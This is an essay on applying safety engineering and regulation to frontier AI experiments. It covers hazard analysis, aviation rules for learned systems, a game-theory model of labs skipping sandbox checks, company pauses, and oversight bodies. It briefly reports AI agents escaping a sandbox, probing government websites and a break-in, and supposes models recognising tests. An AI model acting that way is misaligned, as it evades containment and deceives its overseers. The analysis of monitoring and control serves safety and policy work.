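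Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues did early studies of safety engineering methods for machine learning. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), they interviewed 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry and showed them STPA and failure modes and effects analysis. They concluded that both methods could give useful structure to companies' rather inconsistent ways of assessing social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. In a second study that year, they applied both methods to software that generates images from text. They found hazards in how teams prepared data, how several models worked together, and how people used the product, many of which they would have missed by examining only the model.

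Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI Using STPA* (2025), using the scenario from Korbak and colleagues' sketch. He concluded that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. This is encouraging, but he worked through the scenario on paper, and neither he nor Rismani's team measured whether laboratories that use STPA have fewer accidents.

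Aviation's record gives another reason to take hazard analysis seriously. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the software-related failures of modern aircraft to faults in the safety requirements, and none to faults in verification. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did not properly address the danger of a single faulty sensor. On this evidence, the hardest part of safety work is imagining what could go wrong, and engineers can attempt that for AI too.

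Verification failures may be absent from the accident record because aircraft makers verify their systems so well. Without verification, a different kind of accident could appear, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the missing verification hardly matters.

Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that hazard analysis is difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer does not know where customers will use it. The analysis is easier for an experiment. The laboratory chooses the machines, tools, tasks and people on duty, so it can describe the agent's surroundings much better than it could after a public release.

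### What aviation accepts from machine learning

Aviation regulators have been working on the same problem for several years and have so far kept machine learning out of the functions where a mistake would be most dangerous. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not at first accept learned components in software at level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. It also limits early applications to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and requires training to finish before the system flies.

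EASA's "learning assurance" approach requires developers to show that their data cover the conditions the system will meet, test the finished model on separate data, and estimate how well it will perform on inputs it has never seen. They must also be able to trace each version of a model to the data and training run that produced it. This traceability replaces the link between a requirement and a line of code, which is lost in a trained model. It helps an investigator but does not explain why the model made a particular choice.

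In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned system. It also said a tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. A laboratory could apply that principle to code that an internal model writes, as long as the checking was complete.

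The main international standard for machine learning in aviation, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. According to the presentation, which was based on a draft, the first edition would cover only supervised models that stop learning before use, at level C or below. If a hazard assessment gives a higher level, the developer could not use the standard.

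The hacking agent would fall outside that standard both because it learns by reinforcement and because it could do serious harm. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. EASA's latest draft guidance, released for comment in June, already covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little human involvement (EASA, 2026).

The United States started with a small example, a neural network built by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The FAA and the company treated the network as level D and agreed on what evidence would show that it met the existing rules. They did not treat it more leniently for being one small part of a larger system.

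Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries about ED-324's emphasis on how developers build a model. The agency wants more attention to the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for. Even in aviation, regulators and standards writers have not agreed on how far a good process can make up for a model that nobody can fully check.

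### Which methods carry over

A limit of one failure in a billion is not suitable for an agent's behaviour, because no laboratory could show that it had met the limit. A company that claimed to have met it would be misleading people. Less demanding failure rates can be useful if the laboratory states exactly what counts as a failure and under what conditions.

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority choose the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions, and that a statistical tool then calculate an upper limit on the model's failure probability. This separates the decision about how much risk society should accept from the measurement, and gives a clear pass or fail. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system. But the tool covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, and they acknowledge that its statistical assumptions can fail, as in some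 tests of language models with typing errors. The tool also suits a program that chooses among a few labels better than an agent that takes thousands of actions in a row.

Failure rates are much easier to measure for the safeguards. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can establish very low failure rates for a system that acts rarely but is quick to test. An emergency stop is such a system. If each test takes a minute, 100 copies could complete 300,000 tests in about two days. The result would apply only to the kinds of emergency tested, but engineers can also read the code, because the stop mechanism is ordinary software with a short specification.

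Bloomfield and Rushby favour this general strategy of treating the AI as an untrusted part and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can check thoroughly. A reactor's operators similarly rely on a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, without following every event in the core. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the alternative, trying to make the model safe by further training, to a fox guarding a henhouse.

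The comparison with a reactor is imperfect because a reactor core does not look for flaws in its protection system. The hacking agent is designed to break into computers, and OpenAI's agents got through a sandbox that the company's engineers had built and tested. Guards for such an agent need to withstand an attacker at least as skilled as the agent, and the next agent may be more skilled. This favours physical separation over software barriers for the most dangerous tests.

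Three process duties carry over well because they do not require a specification of the model. An independent engineer can inspect a sandbox without understanding the agent's weights. A laboratory can decide before a run who may stop it and which events require them to. It can also control changes, with some adaptation. The infusion-pump maker could review each new keypad, but a training run may change every weight thousands of times a day, so reviewers would have to focus on changes to tools, network access, monitoring and types of task, and test saved copies of the model at intervals.

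Under aviation's rules for software tools, if the conditions around an approved tool change, the user has to show that the approval still holds. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) proposes applying this principle to the written instructions that govern an AI agent, so that they expire when the agent's circumstances change. The idea is sensible regardless of the merits of Zietsman's own scoring system for such documents, which the paper also promotes.

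Someone could object that duties to follow a process, without numerical targets, may become a formality. The RAF Nimrod that was lost in 2006 had extensive safety paperwork. Airlines have decades of accident records to suggest that their whole system works, while frontier laboratories have very little comparable evidence. These duties are still reasonable precautions, but adopting them does not make a laboratory's experiments as safe as an airline flight.

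As part of aviation's safety method, regulators do not let a learned component control anything that could bring down an airliner if they cannot verify the component. A laboratory that consistently followed this example would postpone some experiments until it could contain them, instead of writing a longer safety case.

### Tests of the methods themselves

Researchers could compare these methods without a dangerous agent by giving 40 teams the same experiment plan, with ten faults hidden in its sandbox, alarms and chain of command. Half the teams would use STPA and half would review the plan in their usual way. If the STPA teams found eight faults on average and the others found five, laboratories would have a good reason to spend the extra hours STPA requires. If there was no difference, they might do better to spend that time on monitoring.

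Safety cases need a different test. Before each run, laboratories could file their claims with an outside body, state their confidence in each one, and later report which proved false. Out of 100 claims made with 95% confidence, about five should prove false. If 30 did, confirmation bias would be a likely explanation, and regulators would know to discount the laboratory's next safety case.

The same records would show whether passing tests predicts behaviour in real use. Suppose a model passes all 300,000 of its tests and then fails 50 of its next 300,000 real tasks. The laboratory would have estimated from the tests that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000, but the true rate would be around 1 in 6,000. It would then have to find out whether its tests were too narrow or the model had recognised that it was being tested.

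## Whether rules change what laboratories do

Even a well-designed rule is useless if laboratories ignore it or drop it once it becomes expensive. Rules that companies write for themselves are especially easy to drop, and competition gives companies a reason to do so.

### A game with two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B are each about to train a hacking agent and could spend three weeks checking the sandbox first. With invented figures, the situation is:

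- They compete for $200 million of business and share it equally if both check or both skip. If only one skips, it launches first and takes $140 million.
- The check costs $20 million.
- Each laboratory that skips might cause an accident that makes customers distrust both companies. This costs each of them $25 million on average.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | A earns $80 million, B earns $80 million | A earns $15 million, B earns $115 million |
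| **A skips** | A earns $115 million, B earns $15 million | A earns $50 million, B earns $50 million |

Whatever B does, A earns $35 million more by skipping the check. It gains $40 million of business and saves $20 million on the check, but incurs $25 million in expected damage. B is in the same position, so both skip and earn $50 million each, although each would have earned $80 million if both had checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out people outside the laboratories whom an escaped agent might hurt, and who would also prefer both laboratories to check.

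If A promises to check and keeps its word, B still does better by skipping, and A is left with $15 million. A shared rule with a large enough penalty changes this. If an inspector catches half of all violations, a fine above $70 million makes skipping unprofitable for both. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53, would not change either laboratory's choice.

The laboratories might also cooperate without a fine if they play repeatedly and can see what the other did. Say each will check for as long as the other does, and skip forever after a betrayal. A laboratory that cheats gains $35 million once and loses $30 million in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating does not pay when:

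35 ≤ 30 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which gives *d* ≥ 0.54

A laboratory that expects the next model to decide the whole race would have a much lower *d*, and might cheat.

The dilemma also depends on how much an accident costs the laboratory that causes it. If the expected damage to its own business from skipping the check exceeded $60 million, the laboratory would run the check regardless of what its competitor did, and a rule would be unnecessary.

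### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic made the kind of promise A makes in the game. The policy described levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model would need at each level. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

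Anthropic (2026) gave competition as its main reason, but it also gave practical ones. The levels had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by then, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

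GovAI also points out that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The promise was also weaker than many people thought. The original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass the same level without equivalent safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

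The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. To comply with it, the company built filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and has kept them in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. The promise therefore worked while compliance was manageable, but Anthropic withdrew the most burdensome part before having to carry it out, much as one would expect from the game.

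### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's experience is more favourable to self-imposed rules. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets a "critical" threshold for hacking. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026 the company concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, a then-unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the framework required this slowdown.

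More pauses followed, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | What the company held back | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, with no end date | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| 26 September | Training of OpenAI's latest models, until it had more safeguards | Agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites |
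| 28 September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend |
| 30 November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the first of these was also the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Condon (2026) describes the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, and Reuters reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

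OpenAI also began to monitor much more of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. When the system raises its most urgent kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement on the June run that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, when work continued unless staff found a reason to stop it.

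These measures take time and money, so it would be unfair to call them publicity, but they are still consistent with the game. After the break-in, a second accident would have hurt OpenAI far more than the first, and lawmakers were paying attention. OpenAI's expected loss from carelessness may have risen enough to make caution worthwhile. Nobody yet knows whether it would make the same choice after two quiet years.

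The pauses were also partial. OpenAI said it was not pausing all research, training or products. It decided for itself when to resume, and it had to stop again in September, although it had never claimed one pause would be enough. It is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approach the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, is revising the rules that bind it.

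Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with the game. No incident prompted it, and the company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls the delay very substantial. He says the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Six weeks is 12–23% of that lead. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. This is a rule about internal deployment, which most laws barely cover.

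A delay may have hurt Anthropic less because OpenAI had been slowing down too. Anthropic's leaders may also care about more than the payoffs in the table. Either way, a company can act carefully without a binding rule, but then no rule prevents it from becoming less careful.

### Why a company would ask to be bound

Both companies have asked for rules that would apply to themselves. In June, Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation" and for governments to block unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he was also asking for limits on training. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the proposals include mandatory testing, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and the power to block the training of models whose abilities outpace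 their safeguards.

In *The AI policy window is open*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national requirements and acknowledged that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules. On 21 September, OpenAI called for shared global standards, including common measurements and incident reporting, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should become relative to people.

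In the game, each laboratory earns $80 million if a rule makes both check and $50 million if neither does, so both have a reason to ask for the rule. A company can sincerely want the rule and still refuse to follow it alone.

The big laboratories may also have less flattering motives. A $20 million check that merely inconveniences a company earning $1 billion could ruin one earning $15 million. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Lehane answers that the requirements should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. That would protect small firms for now, though it might not help one about to catch up.

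Others suspect that safety talk is meant for investors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is weak evidence, since a promise to build the product more slowly could just as easily deter investors.

A laboratory also risks little by asking for a rule that is unlikely to pass. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The details of a request are therefore better evidence than the request itself. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI's November proposal named no first threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well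 a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot check its published figures because they come from its own code. In the game, a standard like this would leave the payoffs unchanged, although common measurements could help laboratories see whether a competitor was cheating. Anthropic would give up much more if Congress granted Amodei's request for a power to block training. OpenAI took a more concrete step when it endorsed four California bills, some of which it had earlier declined to support.

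### How Boeing came to check its own work

Binding rules can fail too, even in aviation. The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told senators that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

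One system on the aircraft, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction within seconds, so it did not rate the failure as catastrophic and let MCAS rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

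A good rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe was already in force, but it did not protect the passengers because Boeing underrated the hazard and the FAA lacked the information to object. The people who were supposed to check for the FAA also worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey cited by a House of Representatives committee, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" in that role.

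However, the FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX, and it did so for 20 months, though only after many other countries had acted. In 2020 Congress also tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers. No outside body has equivalent power over an AI company's research. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, since frontier laboratories employ many of the few people who understand their models. The 737 MAX is a reason to control that delegation carefully, for example by having the regulator choose and pay the checkers. Boeing would have had even less outside scrutiny under voluntary rules, so the case does not support returning to them.

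### What ethics boards cost and catch

Medical experiments have required prior review for about 50 years. The US Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. The experiment ended in 1972 after a newspaper exposed it, and Congress passed a law on review boards two years later. A board following today's rules could not approve such a study.

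The time review takes is easier to measure than the harm it prevents. Lee Green and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, describe sending one low-risk study to 43 sites run by the US veterans' health service. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals, or about 109 hours per site. The study was the same everywhere, so much of the variation must have come from the review boards.

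Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of institutional review boards in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*. They found much evidence of delays and inconsistent decisions, but no study that measured how well the boards protect the people in experiments.

In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office ran a more direct test. It invented a company and a surgical gel, then asked three commercial review boards to approve a trial of the gel on people. Two refused because they thought the trial was dangerous, but the third approved it. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows that formal approval can mean very little.

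Boards may still be effective despite this evidence, which could miss dangerous experiments that researchers dropped or redesigned before a board saw them. The study of ethics flags at ICLR has the same gap, since it could not follow abandoned projects. For AI, the medical evidence supports reviewing the few experiments that could hurt outsiders, with common criteria and occasional tests of the reviewers, but gives little reason to send every student's project to a committee.

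### What the first SB 53 reports could show

California's new law, SB 53, should eventually provide evidence about AI itself. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents reported under the law. Until then, the clearest effects are on paperwork, such as the separate compliance framework Anthropic has published to meet its legal duties.

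The number of incidents in the first summary will be hard to interpret. Ten reports could mean that laboratories are dangerous or that they report incidents honestly, and zero could mean that the definition of an incident is too narrow. A better test would be to ask the state how many of the intrusions already disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic had to be reported under the law. If few or none did, legislators should change the definition before drawing conclusions about safety.

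### An industry body with legal force

FINRA, the stockbrokers' body, is a model that falls between a company's own policy and a government regulator. The industry pays for it, most brokers who deal with the public must belong, and it can fine or expel them. Its rules bind because an expelled broker loses its business, and that loss could easily exceed the $35 million gain from cheating in the game.

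In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

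Industry money could pay for talented staff and the computing power for large tests, but it might also influence the results. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded testing to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. The council would go further and keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe", while letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also wants evaluators to have guaranteed access to models, since an evaluator that depends on a company's permission can test only what the company chooses to show.

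FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a special committee of its board found that the organisation had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before the scheme collapsed. Its failure to act was partly due to doubt about whether it had authority over the offshore certificates of deposit Stanford was selling.

An AI body could have a similar problem with research, because a review before release would miss models like the Hugging Face prototype. To change how laboratories run experiments, the body would need authority over training and internal use, and a penalty such as loss of access to the American market. Without these, it would mainly check products, even if its board were fully independent.

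### When rules become paperwork

Some safety experts think these arrangements matter less than safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine what staff do when safety conflicts with a deadline. On this view, people who do not care about safety will complete the required paperwork without changing how they work. AI companies may find such a culture hard to build because serious accidents are rare and often hurt people outside the company. Unlike a pilot, a researcher who skips a safety check is usually not in danger from the result.

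Surgery offers unusually good evidence on whether rules change practice. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after the researchers introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world, with training and local leaders. Ontario then told its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied 101 hospitals and found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance, although the hospitals reported very high compliance.

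One explanation is that some surgical teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to start. But Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with, so they had less room to improve, and the earlier study had no control group. The comparison supports the claim that an order alone achieves less than an order with training and committed staff, but not the stronger claim that rules achieve nothing without a safety culture.

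Rules can also help create a safety culture. OpenAI's 30-minute limit gives a junior employee a reason to stop an expensive run without having to win an argument with a manager. But if 99 of every 100 alerts are false, tired staff may start dismissing all of them just before the limit, and the rule could become a formality. The company could test for this by staging realistic alarms without warning and counting how often staff pause the run.

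### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers would do better to count decisions than to compare regulated and unregulated laboratories or count accidents. They could record, for example, how often an alert led to a pause, how long the pause lasted, what it cost and who allowed the work to resume. A simple comparison of laboratories will not work because there are few frontier companies and most come under several of the same laws. Accidents are too rare to be a useful measure, and a company that looks harder for them will find more.

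Unannounced inspections could show whether laboratories follow a rule when they don't expect an inspector. Suppose examiners choose 200 hacking tests at random and announce only half of their visits. If they find an unsafe sandbox in 5 of the 100 announced visits and 25 of the 100 unannounced ones, laboratories are preparing for inspections and neglecting the rule the rest of the time. If they find five in each group, either following the rule has probably become routine or the laboratories would have been that careful without it. A regulator could distinguish between these explanations by introducing the requirement for some kinds of experiment six months before others and checking whether sandboxes improve first where the rule applies.

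Self-regulation needs a harder test, which is whether a laboratory keeps an expensive safeguard when no accident is in the news and a competitor has just dropped the same one. The case for binding rules would be much weaker if several companies did this for several years and outsiders could confirm it. If they instead dropped their safeguards one after another, the two-laboratory game would describe the industry well.
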